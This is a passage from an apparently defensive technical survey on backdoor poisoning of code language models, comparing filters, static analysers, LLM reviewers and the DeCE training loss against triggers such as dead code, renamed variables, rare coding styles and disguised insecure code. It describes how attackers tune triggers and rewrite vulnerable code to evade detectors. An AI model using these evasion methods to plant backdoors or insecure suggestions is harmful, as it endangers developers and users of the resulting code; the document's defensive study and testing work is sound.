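The filter also assumes that the same trigger tokens recur in many samples. In the example above, `rb` reached a total of 44 bits from 219 poisoned functions. With 22 poisoned functions, its total would be 4.4 bits, and `hex` would rank above it. Sun and colleagues got 100% recall at every poisoning rate they tested, from 1% to 50%, and also on a set of only 1,000 functions. A small number of poisoned samples can therefore be enough when they make up a large share of the data. These tests don't cover a case such as 20 poisoned files among 80,000, where the trigger would have to outrank the rare names in 79,980 clean files. The ten highest-ranking tokens might all be harmless, and the filter would then delete clean samples and keep the poisoned ones.

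Adaptive triggers and triggers built from ordinary names weaken the same assumption. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that KillBadCode missed triggers designed to blend in, and cautions that high recall alone doesn't prove a filter has found the real trigger. A defender should therefore read the ten tokens, which takes a minute and may show whether the filter has found a planted suffix or only an abbreviation the project uses often.

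KillBadCode examines only code, so it would miss a trigger in a comment, such as the licence notice that Rubel and colleagues used. It also does not reliably remove natural backdoors. When Chen and colleagues applied it to ordinary defect-detection data, the ASR of natural triggers rose from 37.7% to 43.6% for CodeBERT and fell from 68.1% to 62.5% for UniXcoder, another pretrained model. The tokens behind a natural backdoor can be normal in context, and deleting such tokens would not make the code more predictable.

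## Testing filters against triggers that blend into the code

An attacker can run a published filter on their own poisoned code and keep changing the trigger until the filter misses it. Results on crude triggers therefore show only how a filter performs against attackers who don't do this. KillBadCode, which looks for tokens that make code less predictable, caught every poisoned sample in its creators' 20 tests. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested it on Python functions at a 5% poisoning rate. It still caught nearly all the samples with fixed or grammar-generated dead code, but only 23% to 29% when the attacker chose new variable names to suit each function. Judging by the published scores, roughly 7% to 11% of the samples it flagged in the variable-name tests were poisoned, compared with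 the 5% expected from flagging at random.

### Five kinds of trigger

Filters mostly rely on three signals. A trigger repeats across samples, it raises the code's perplexity, and it shifts the poisoned samples' representations in a shared direction. This table lists five kinds of trigger, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect:

| Trigger | Which signals weaken |
|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | None: the same odd lines appear in every poisoned sample |
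| Grammar-generated dead code | Exact repetition, although words such as `random` and `raise` still recur |
| One fixed identifier | Perplexity, if the name is an ordinary one; the name still repeats |
| Names chosen for each sample | Repetition and perplexity, and often the shared direction |
| Rewritten program structure | Perplexity, because every token is normal; the shared direction can get lost among ordinary differences in style |

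Here is a harmless example of the last two:

```python
# original
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
    return result

# names changed to suit this function
def total(items):
    amount = 0
    for item in items:
        amount += item
    return amount

# structure changed
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        result = result + prices[i]
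        i = i + 1
    return result
```

All three versions return the same total for a list of prices, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to any of them.

Dead code written by a language model can look like a real calculation, so it falls somewhere between obvious triggers and well-hidden ones. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, the CodeDetector filter caught all the poisoned samples from four simpler attacks but missed some that contained model-written dead code.

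### Names chosen for each function

The best-known attack of this kind is AFRAIDOOR, from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*. It renames the variables in each function, using a small separate model to find names that make the attacker's output more likely. Two poisoned functions may share no new names.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested AFRAIDOOR on three pretrained code models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART. They poisoned 5% of the training data for two tasks, summarising Python functions and predicting their names (method naming). Even when the spectral signatures filter removed 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker had planted, it caught 6.87% of the AFRAIDOOR samples in summarisation, which is no better than chance, and 36.80% in method naming. After filtering, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 92.98% in summarisation and 77.05% in method naming.

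The results for the other two filters are less informative. Activation clustering failed against dead code as well. With AFRAIDOOR in summarisation, its smaller cluster contained 48.31% of the dataset, and less than a tenth of that cluster was poisoned. For ONION, the researchers checked as many of the most suspicious words as the trigger contained. In summarisation, 13.22% of those words belonged to the trigger for AFRAIDOOR, against 41.58% for fixed dead code. In method naming, the figure for fixed dead code was only 15.75%, so ONION was poor at finding either. (The paper's introduction says that ONION detected 2.55% of AFRAIDOOR triggers. This seems to be a mislabelled spectral-signature result, because the two figures given for comparison match the spectral results exactly.)

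Three programmers with at least four years of Python experience also looked for poisoned functions by hand. They found all the fixed triggers, in 44 minutes on average. One of them noticed a repeated exception and used the editor's search function to find the rest. The programmers found 88.89% of the grammar-generated triggers in 67 minutes. They found 4.45% of the AFRAIDOOR triggers in 126 minutes, and about 97% of the functions they flagged were clean. One participant eventually resorted to marking messy code as poisoned.

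### A later study with the opposite result

Le and colleagues also attacked CodeBERT on Python summarisation, but spectral signatures stopped the adaptive trigger more easily than dead code. These are the ASRs after defence:

| Trigger and poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |
| Fixed dead code, 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |

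Differences in the filter's settings probably explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used one to three singular vectors, whereas Le and colleagues' later study usually used ten. Le and colleagues' best settings could also remove more of the data. At 5% poisoning, removing 15% of the data left a training set in which 0.33% of the samples had the adaptive trigger, so the filter had removed about 94% of the poisoned samples.

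The few poisoned samples left after filtering also did less damage. With 0.33% of the remaining data poisoned, the adaptive backdoor no longer worked, while fixed dead code still had an ASR of 28.07% with only 0.17% poisoned. Le and colleagues conclude that adaptive triggers are harder to plant when very little of the data is poisoned, which makes sense because a model can learn one repeated snippet from fewer examples than a loose family of names. An attacker who wants a hard-to-detect trigger may therefore need more poisoned samples.

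The two studies calculate the ASR after defence differently. Yang and colleagues count inputs that the filter blocked as failed attacks, whereas Le and colleagues leave them out. Leaving them out would give an equal or higher ASR for the same model, so the difference in method can't explain the lower figures in Le and colleagues' later study.

The size of the test may matter more. The rates of 38.95% and 13.68% exactly match 37 and 13 successes out of 95. If the number of test cases fell with the poisoning rate, the 0% at 1% poisoning might be based on only about ten functions. But neither small samples nor different settings fully explain why the adaptive trigger failed while fixed dead code survived at 98.25%.

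Other studies don't settle the matter. The next table shows the share of poisoned samples that spectral signatures caught, with ranges where a study used several datasets. The third study is by Ye and colleagues.

| Study and test | Fixed dead code | AFRAIDOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, summarisation, 5% poison | 99.33% | 6.87% |
| Yang and colleagues, method naming, 5% | 93.47% | 36.80% |
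| Chang and colleagues, summarisation, 5% | 16–22% | 2–4% |
| Chang and colleagues, method naming, 5% | 32–39% | 8–11% |
| Ye and colleagues, CodeT5, 10% | 43.60% | 81.68% |
| Ye and colleagues, StarCoder, 10% | 23.20% | 43.59% |

Ye and colleagues used a higher poisoning rate, which makes detection easier. They also say in one place that AFRAIDOOR uses rare token sequences, which doesn't match the original design, so their version may differ. A filter's result against "adaptive triggers" in one set-up therefore may not hold in another.

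Le and colleagues also found that the adaptive samples their filter missed tended to be longer than the ones it caught when it used CodeBERT's representations, but shorter when it used CodeT5's. Combining the two models' rankings might therefore catch more poison than using either alone, though the researchers didn't try this.

### Rare coding styles as triggers

In December 2025, Ye and colleagues tested triggers that replace a common way of writing something with a rarer equivalent, such as a different loop or a different way to add one to a counter. These triggers add nothing to the code and use no strange names. Ye and colleagues list 25 such patterns for C, C++ and Java, and a trigger can combine several.

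With 5% of the training data poisoned, these triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 93% on CodeBERT in defect detection, clone detection, code translation and code repair. With 1% poisoned, the ASR ranged from 70.46% in defect detection to 97.65% in code repair. On the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder, with 10% poisoned, the ASR was between 93% and 98%.

Four automated filters, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, caught an average of 18.39% of the poisoned samples on CodeT5 and 21.14% on StarCoder. Their averages against AFRAIDOOR, dead code and a fixed suffix were between 52% and 66%. On StarCoder, the two newest filters, BadActs and DAN, did worse than random selection, catching 2.40% and 3.47% of the poisoned samples while flagging over 4.6% of the clean ones.

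People found the rewritten code hard to spot too, but the gap was smaller than in the 2023 test. Two groups of ten participants voted on which samples were poisoned. They caught 42% and 50% of the style triggers, and 58% and 75% of the AFRAIDOOR ones. About a quarter of the code they reviewed was poisoned, far more than in a real dataset.

A style trigger has to be rare in clean code to work well. When about 60% of the clean code already contained the pattern, the average attack success rate fell below 50%. A defender could therefore parse the dataset for rare styles, but most of the matches would be clean. One trigger pattern, an unusual loop layout, appears in 1.71% of C samples in The Stack. At that rate, a dataset of 80,000 files would have about 1,370 clean files with the pattern, which would make 20 poisoned ones hard to find. In a labelled dataset, checking whether a rare style nearly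 always comes with the same label would be more useful.

### Rewriting the code in a standard form

A defender can also try to erase the trigger without finding it, by normalising the code, or rewriting every sample in a standard form, before training. For identifier triggers, this could mean replacing all local variable names with `v1`, `v2` and so on. This renaming should work against AFRAIDOOR, but it also removes useful clues such as `password_length`, and a code generator trained on the result would learn to write hard-to-read code. Normalising suits classifiers better, provided the company normalises the code it later sends to the model in the same way.

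Style is harder to standardise because the defender doesn't know which style is the trigger. Ye and colleagues tried three rewrites against a backdoor triggered by a loop layout, at 5% poisoning:

| Rewrite | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 89.09% |
| All loops of this kind into a different layout | 7.15% |
| An unrelated style choice | 88.95% |
| All loops of this kind into the trigger's layout | 99.23% |

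The last result is easy to avoid. A trigger has to be rare, so a defender who always converts code to the most common style is unlikely to spread it. The second-last result is the more serious problem, because a rewriting tool would have to cover every style choice an attacker might use. Covering only some of them may achieve little against a combined trigger. In one backdoor that combined a loop layout with a way of incrementing counters, the ASR averaged 81.34% with both parts present and 79.61% with the loop layout alone.

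Ye and colleagues also asked ten language models to rewrite 100 samples for each attack in a standard style. The models removed 92% to 100% of the AFRAIDOOR triggers, 93% to 100% of the dead code and 78% to 99% of the fixed suffixes, but only 48% to 77% of the style triggers. Ye and colleagues call Qwen2.5-14B the most effective at this, but in their results it removed the fewest triggers and Llama 3 70B removed the most. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

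Even a 77% removal rate isn't enough to rely on, because if an attacker had planted 800 samples, about 184 would keep their trigger. The study counted how many triggers disappeared but didn't retrain a model on the rewritten code, so it doesn't show how much the ASR would fall. Rewriting also leaves the attacker's false labels in place, and it can create new ones if the language model repairs a bug in a function labelled "defective". Ye and colleagues consider rewriting too expensive for routine use on millions of files. A company with a few thousand functions could afford it, but should also test the rewritten code and run a filter.

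### A stress test for a filter

A company can test a filter on a copy of its own dataset by planting triggers with a harmless target, such as an odd but innocuous summary. It should keep the copy and the resulting models away from production. The test could go as follows:

1. **Measure the starting point.** Train a model on the data before planting anything, and record how often each trigger already produces the target. In defect detection, Lee and colleagues found rates between 51% and 63%, depending on the trigger. In clone detection, they were about 8%.
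2. **Plant several kinds of trigger, one at a time.** Use all five kinds in the first table, dead code written by a language model, and a combination of two styles. Add a trigger designed specifically to evade this filter.
3. **Choose the poisoned samples by number.** In a dataset of 80,000 files, try 20, 80, 800 and 4,000, which are rates of 0.025%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Run the filter on an unpoisoned copy too, to see how much clean code it discards.
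4. **Check that each attack works without the filter.** At low rates, some don't. When Lee and colleagues replaced constants with equivalent expressions in a random 0.1% of a defect-detection dataset, the ASR was 53.80%, below the clean model's 58.13%.
5. **Fix the filter's settings in advance.** Tune them on some kinds of trigger and test them on others. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) did this with a trained detector, leaving one poisoning technique at a time out of its training data and then testing the detector on that technique.
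6. **Retrain on the filtered data and measure the ASR.** Send every triggered input to the new model without screening any of them first, and count the poisoned samples that remained in the training set.
7. **Repeat the whole test at least five times, with different poisoned samples.** In clone detection, a fixed dead-code trigger at 0.1% had an average ASR of 60% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Ye and colleagues report ASRs of 59%, 75%, 77% and 86% in different tests of the same loop trigger at 1% poisoning.

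When a trigger uses names chosen for each sample, the tester should choose them using a different dataset from the victim's, as a real attacker probably would. In Chang and colleagues' method-naming tests on CodeT5, AFRAIDOOR's attack success rate fell from 77% to between 64% and 67% when the attacker prepared it on a different dataset. Their own newer attack stayed at about 77%, so testing only against AFRAIDOOR could make the filter look better than it is.

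The company should run the test for each task and programming language it uses. Yang, Le and Chang's teams all tested AFRAIDOOR on Python. When Ye and colleagues tried the attack on code summarisation in other languages, its attack success rate was 99.79% for PHP but 74.15% for JavaScript.

The filter passes if the retrained model's ASR stays close to the starting point for every trigger in every run, and the filter doesn't remove too much clean code. This would be good evidence that it can stop these triggers, at these rates, in this kind of dataset. It wouldn't show that the original dataset is clean, or that the filter can stop triggerless poisoning. A filter can also do well in a small test by luck. If it misses 14% of poisoned samples on average, it still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a single run.

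## Looking for planted insecure suggestions, where no label is wrong

Filters for poisoned classifiers look for a trigger, a mismatched label or both. Triggerless poisoning of a code generator leaves neither in the training data, so the defender has to look for the insecure code itself.

### Why nothing in the file is false

There are four reasons to expect this kind of poison to be very hard to find:

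1. No label contradicts the code. The "right answer" for a code generator is whatever the programmer wrote next, whether that was `render_template()` or the unsafe `jinja2.Template().render()` from the Flask example.
2. Honest programmers write unsafe lines too. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, searched 18,310 public repositories for the unsafe code they planned to plant. They found 504 examples of a flaw that can expose files outside the intended folder, 87 of one that loads untrusted data unsafely, and seven of the unsafe Flask line.
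3. Activation clustering has no labels to divide the samples by, and across a whole dataset a few unsafe lines matter much less than the difference between a parser and a web page.
4. Ordinary tests barely change. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80,000 files, 0.2% of them poisoned, and found no harm to the models' perplexity on 10,000 other files. The poisoned models also did about as well as the original on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

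Planted code has no wrong label to find, but it still has to repeat, which makes it harder to hide. A poisoning rate of 0.2% meant 160 files, and 160 uses of a Flask call that appears only seven times in 18,310 repositories would stand out in a simple count. Counting helps less with flaws that are already common. The attacks also worked best with the two more common flaws, so an attacker has two reasons to choose a common flaw.

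A planted insecure line is still insecure, so a defender can search for vulnerabilities without knowing whether an attacker or a careless programmer wrote them. A code generator shouldn't learn from either. Some false alarms therefore do much less harm than they do for a classifier, because discarding an honest programmer's vulnerable function probably improves the corpus.

Searching for vulnerabilities fails if the attacker has a different goal, because security scanners would not flag the resulting code. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries instead of a competitor's.

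### Three attacks and what they showed about static analysis

A static analyser typically parses a file and checks the result against a set of rules. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three kinds. String matching looks for particular names or calls. Constant analysis checks fixed values, such as an encryption key that is too short. Dataflow analysis follows data through the program, for example from a web form to a database command.

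The first well-known attack on code completion left the insecure code visible in the poisoned files. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues poisoned two early completion models to suggest, among other things, ECB, an insecure encryption mode. Aghakhani and colleagues later applied the same method to the Flask example, and a single existing rule in Semgrep, a widely used analyser, found every poisoned file. Schuster and colleagues also tried to detect the poison with clustering and spectral signatures, but both had high false positive rates.

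Aghakhani and colleagues then hid the insecure code in comments and docstrings (descriptions inside the code), which analysers usually skip. The models still learned to suggest it as working code. In tests on a 350-million-parameter model, at least one of ten suggestions was insecure for 41.25% of the relevant prompts, compared with 41.88% when the code was not hidden. A second version, TrojanPuzzle, also left the most revealing part of the insecure line out of the poisoned files, so a search for the whole line would find nothing. This version produced an insecure suggestion for 20.42% of the prompts, about half as many.

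A developer can defeat both versions by deleting comments before training, but comments help a model learn what code is for. Scanning the code inside comments would let the developer keep more of them, although it could still overlook an incomplete line.

The 2024 attack, CodeBreaker, put the poison back in the working code but disguised it. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code repeatedly until three analysers no longer flagged it. They then tested the results on two analysers they had not used in the rewriting. SonarCloud missed between 94% and 100% of the samples for each vulnerability it had a rule for. CodeQL caught 38% of the samples for one vulnerability and 18% for another, but none for eight of the fifteen. A second analyser is therefore worth running, but an attacker could add it to the rewriting process too.

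For a defender with a corpus to check, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose rules for the weaknesses that would do the most damage in the code the model will write.
2. Scan comments and docstrings as well as working code.
3. Run at least two analysers that work in different ways.
4. Remove or repair what they flag, and check a sample of the findings by hand.
5. Count the findings by rule and by publisher. Twenty uses of one rare call from a single account deserve an investigation, even if each file looks like an honest mistake.

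### Testing filters on poison without a trigger

Improta compared static analysis with the two main representation filters in 2025. She fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, to produce Python code from a written description of a task. She built the dataset partly by hand and trained on about 1,200 samples, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of them poisoned. To poison a sample, she kept the description and replaced the secure code with an insecure version that did the same job.

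The table compares spectral signatures and Semgrep against a filter that flags a random tenth of the data. Precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

| Filter | Precision, 5% poison | Recall, 5% poison | Precision, 20% poison | Recall, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 5% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 14% | 28% | 50% | 25% |
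| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 7% | 8% | 25% | 12% |
| Semgrep | 30% | 58% | 80% | 62% |

Spectral signatures found poisoned samples no better than chance with CodeBERT, which also wrote poor code, and barely better than chance with AST-T5. With CodeT5+, the flagged samples were about two and a half times as likely to be poisoned as random ones, but that signal is still too weak to rely on.

The test may understate how well the method can work. The filter examined the output of each model's encoder, which reads the task description, but the attacker had changed only the code that the decoder learns to write. A filter that used the decoder's representations might do better.

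Activation clustering was unstable. Improta tried four versions, combining two dimensionality reduction methods with two clustering algorithms. On clean data, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the samples and another only 1%. The best F1 score at 20% poisoning was 0.40, only slightly better than the 0.33 that flagging every sample would have scored.

Semgrep was clearly the best of the three. Its precision rose with the poisoning rate, but mostly because there was more poison to find. Its recall hardly changed, from 58% to 62%, since an analyser checks each sample separately and doesn't need a large group of similar ones. This is an advantage over representation filters when poison is rare.

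False alarms are the main problem when few files are poisoned. Semgrep flagged 91 of the 1,200 samples in the clean dataset, or 7.6%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a company with 80,000 files, 20 of them poisoned, would get about 6,000 false alarms and catch about 12 of the poisoned files. It could do without the flagged files, but about eight poisoned ones would remain. Nobody had disguised the insecure code in this test, so Semgrep would probably do worse against an attack like CodeBreaker.

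Improta measured only detection and didn't retrain the models on the filtered data. At a 5% poisoning rate, filtering with Semgrep would have left 25 poisoned samples among 1,085, or 2.3%. She notes that real attacks can succeed at poisoning rates below 3%.

### Asking a language model to review the code

A language model can review code without hand-written rules. The defender splits each file into functions, sends them to the model one at a time, and asks it to identify any vulnerabilities and the lines responsible. The prompt can be open-ended or name a specific weakness to look for. A person or a second model then checks the functions that the first model flags.

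In 2024, GPT-4 was poor at spotting vulnerabilities in disguised code. The CodeBreaker attack used GPT-4 to disguise samples further until GPT-4 itself no longer recognised the vulnerability. GPT-4 also raised false alarms, flagging all 20 harmless snippets that used Python's `eval()` function and 13 of 20 that decoded harmless encoded text.

Newer models are much better at finding these vulnerabilities. In their 2026 paper on auditing code generators, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 samples covering the same 15 vulnerabilities. Half were "transformed" to evade static analysis, and half were "obfuscated" to evade GPT-4 as well. This table shows the share that each model found:

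| Model | Transformed, open question | Obfuscated, open question | Transformed, weakness named | Obfuscated, weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 12.00% | 67.33% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 94.67% | 100% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 88.67% | 99.33% | 100% |

As expected, GPT-4 scores low on the obfuscated samples, which were built to evade it. An attacker today would tune the disguise against a current model. The benchmark therefore shows that old disguises no longer work, which helps a company cleaning an old corpus, but it is weaker evidence about new disguises.

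Every sample in the benchmark is vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. The results include no false positive rate, which matters when reviewing a corpus. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of 80,000 files would raise 800 false alarms.

What should count as a false alarm can also be unclear. When Yan and colleagues tested unpoisoned code generators, the models often wrote a line that opens a program to connections from any network. Security guidelines treat this as a weakness, but the line is common in tutorials. The researchers had to tell their reviewing model to ignore that form of the weakness.

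Fine-tuners can now afford to have a language model review their training files. In the same paper's experiments, GPT-5 mini cost roughly half a cent per review of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. Reviewing 80,000 files of that size would cost about $400 to $600. Reviewing the 784 million files in the deduplicated Stack v2 would cost several million dollars, so a corpus owner might review only the files that use security-sensitive functions.

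### A study in which language-model review failed

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, report much worse results on training data. Their main subject is CodeTracer, a tool for tracing an insecure suggestion back to the files that caused it, but they also tested four existing defences. They mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for TrojanPuzzle) into 80,000 clean Python files. The table shows the share of the poisoned files that each defence missed in the Flask example:

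| Poisoned files | CodeQL | Language model | k-means clustering | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 53% | 77% | 73% | 91% |
| Insecure code in comments | 100% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 100% | 89% | 91% | 72% |
| Disguised against static analysis | 83% | 85% | 83% | 88% |
| Disguised against GPT-4 | 100% | 67% | 77% | 87% |
| Disguised against ChatGPT | 100% | 64% | 82% | 55% |

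The language model's results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5 mini's 94.67%. Gao and colleagues don't say which model they used for this comparison or what prompt they gave it, so any explanation is partly a guess.

A weak model is probably not the whole explanation. In its last step, CodeTracer uses a language model to judge whether a training file shows the same unsafe behaviour as a reported suggestion. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, missed at most 4% of the poisoned files in this step. Their job was easier because they received a detailed description of the flaw and a shortlist of 500 files, but the result shows that even fairly modest models can recognise the insecure code when given such a description.

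The question put to the model is a more likely cause. The unknown model missed more of the files with plain insecure code than of those with code disguised against GPT-4. If the disguise had been the difficulty, it should have missed more of the disguised files. A model asked whether a file looks poisoned or malicious might well pass an ordinary Flask call and flag strangely written code, whereas a question about cross-site scripting would give it a reason to flag both.

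The 300-sample benchmark supports this explanation. With the open question, GPT-5 mini found only four of the ten transformed samples of the same Flask weakness. It found all ten when the question named the weakness. (GPT-5.4 found all ten either way.)

File length may have contributed too. Each benchmark sample was written to contain a vulnerability, whereas a training file can have one insecure line among hundreds of harmless ones.

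A company can test these explanations on its own data before it relies on a reviewer. It could insert known insecure lines into copies of its files, then compare how well the reviewer finds them when asked an open question or about a named weakness, and when given a whole file or a single function. It should also run the reviewer on code that people have already checked, to measure false alarms. Until someone publishes such a comparison, naming the weakness and reviewing one function at a time seems safer.

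### When the developer's formatting is the trigger

All these methods assume the defender has the poisoned files. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes an open code model and publishes the result, so the people who download it never see the training data. The trigger is the formatting of the code the developer has already written, such as the line breaks and spacing produced by Yapf, an automatic Python formatter.

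A team's formatter applies its style to every file, so the developers supply the trigger themselves. The researchers examined the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% enforced a style on contributions. Millions of developers use editor plugins that apply such formatting automatically, according to the conference summary of *Poison with Style*.

The main experiments poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model, separately for each of five weaknesses. The next table shows how often the models wrote vulnerable code when they completed real scripts related to the weakness:

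| Weakness | Original model, trigger style | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Access to files outside a folder | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Operating-system command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

This attack would be difficult to carry out through somebody else's corpus, so it mainly threatens people who download models. Each poisoned training set had between about 13,600 and 32,700 samples, and around half of them had the trigger style and vulnerable code. The attacker also first trained the model on a large set of real scripts to recognise different styles.

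Poisoning this heavy lowered scores on ordinary tests. The original model solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems, while the poisoned ones solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. The paper describes these losses as small, but a downloader who compared a fine-tuned model with its original could notice a drop of six to ten points on MBPP. Honest fine-tuning can also lower scores, so a drop would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove poisoning.

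Tran and colleagues tried several defences:

- **Safety instructions.** Telling the model to avoid the weakness made almost no difference. For input validation, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94.9% on the researchers' generated test scripts, with or without the instruction.
- **SVEN**, which adds a learned prefix to steer a model towards secure code. The ASR fell to about 20%, but largely because the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.
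- **Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts.** On a smaller poisoned model, this lowered the ASR by at most 12 points, for SQL injection. For command injection, it also raised the share of vulnerable code written without the trigger from 22.3% to 41.6%.
- **BEEAR**, which trains a model to behave safely even when its internal representations are disturbed. The ASR fell by 3 to 15 points.

According to the paper's text, the ASR stayed above 75% after fine-tuning and above 80% after BEEAR, but its own results for SQL injection are lower, at 60.2% and 57.8%. Even these rates are far too high for either method to count as a successful defence.

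Reformatting the developer's code before sending it to the model is a more direct defence. Changing parts of the trigger style only partly weakened the attack, and an attacker could restore much of its effect by training the model on altered versions of the style.

Checking the finished code looks more promising. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL found the vulnerability in the completed script, so a developer who ran the same CodeQL checks on every completed script would have caught all the successful attacks in the table. An attacker could try to avoid detection by combining the style trigger with disguised code, but the study didn't test that combination.

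A downloader can also test the model for the trigger. Python has only a few common styles, so it is practical to format the same unfinished scripts in each one, ask the model to complete them, and compare how often CodeQL flags the completions. For most of the weaknesses in the table, the gap between styles was large enough that a few dozen scripts would probably reveal it.

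## Limiting a backdoor during training and by later fine-tuning

If filters miss some of the poisoned code, a developer who controls the training can still make the backdoor harder to learn, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove it with further training.

### Early learning

A model tends to fit the common patterns in its training data before the rare ones, which researchers call early learning. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this in code models with 125 to 350 million parameters. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured the BLEU score on clean inputs and the attack success rate (ASR) on inputs containing the backdoor trigger. BLEU stayed roughly flat, while the ASR started low and then jumped, in one test to near 90% by the third epoch.

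One way to limit a backdoor is to stop training early. A defence called moderate-fitting similarly limits the model's capacity, the learning rate or the number of epochs, but it cut CodeBERT's BLEU score from 56 to 33 on a set of 1,600 Python tasks. Early stopping may also come too late, since two epochs of training on 46,680 Java repair examples, 1% of them poisoned, were enough to produce attack success rates of 89% to 99%.

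A defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) of an unknown trigger. They can plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data and watch when the model learns it, but the model may learn the attacker's trigger at a different time. When about 47 of the Java examples were poisoned, the ASR on CodeT5 was 91% for a dead-code trigger and 5.5% for a trigger that used names chosen to suit each sample.

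### How DeCE changes the loss

Training reduces a number called the loss. Most code models use cross-entropy, which for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that appears in the training file. The slope of this loss is −1/p. Its size is 1,000 for a poisoned token with a probability of 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Yang, Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes training concentrate on poisoned samples.

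Their alternative, DeCE (deceptive cross-entropy), changes both the correct answer and the prediction before comparing them:

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V

p′ = αᵉp + (1 − αᵉ)y′

loss = −Σ y′ ln p′

Here y is 1 for the token in the file and 0 for every other token, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and e is the epoch number. The sum runs over the vocabulary, and training averages the result over the tokens in the sample. The first line is label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the token in the file to the other tokens. Without it, the gradients vanished and BLEU fell to zero. The second line blends the model's prediction with the smoothed labels, so p′ can't get close to zero for the token in the file.

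Suppose α is 0.99, ε is 0.1 and training has reached epoch 10, so αᵉ is about 0.904. For a poisoned token with p = 0.001 and a large vocabulary,

p′ ≈ 0.904 × 0.001 + 0.096 × 0.9 ≈ 0.087

The slope shrinks from 1,000 to about 0.9 × 0.904 / 0.087, or 9.4. The reduced slope cannot exceed αᵉ/(1 − αᵉ), which falls from 99 in the first epoch to 9.5 in the tenth.

Calling cross-entropy's gradient "unbounded" is a little misleading, though. A model computes p from a raw score, and the slope with respect to that score is 1 − p in size, which never exceeds 1. The table uses this measure to show how strongly each loss pushes the model towards a token at epoch 10, counting only that token's own term:

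| Token in the training file | p | Cross-entropy | DeCE | Share of the push that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very implausible poison | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Plausible insecure code | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 46% |
| Ordinary clean code | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 80% |

In effect, DeCE keeps the model from learning code to which it assigns very low probability. This should work well against backdoors that produce unusual code, but less well against those that produce a flaw honest programmers often write. It could also slow the learning of rare but legitimate code.

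### What DeCE achieved

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested DeCE on two sets of tasks that mix Python or Java with database queries, and on Java code repair. The attacks aimed to make the models produce either a database condition that is always true or an infinite loop. They poisoned 5% of the data for the query tasks and 1% for code repair. DeCE reduced the attack success rate to 0.05% or less in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger.

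These are averages over the three datasets, with a word inserted three times in the request as the trigger for the query tasks and dead code as the trigger for code repair:

| Defence | CodeT5 BLEU | CodeT5 ASR | CodeGen BLEU | CodeGen ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.37 | 98.53% | 69.07 | 96.06% |
| BKI, a keyword filter | 69.89 | 83.04% | 68.45 | 85.84% |
| In-trust loss | 70.44 | 99.12% | 68.90 | 95.13% |
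| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.36 | 30.35% | 67.88 | 5.69% |
| Moderate-fitting | 67.46 | 31.17% | 66.73 | 59.09% |
| DeCE | 68.98 | 0.02% | 68.83 | 0.00% |

The DeCE paper says that the method doesn't sacrifice BLEU, which is roughly true compared with normal training on poisoned data, but not compared with normal training on clean data. On the Python tasks, CodeT5 scored 75.33 when trained normally on clean data, 70.60 when trained normally on poisoned data, and 70.26 when trained with DeCE on poisoned data. Most of the loss therefore came from the poisoning rather than from DeCE.

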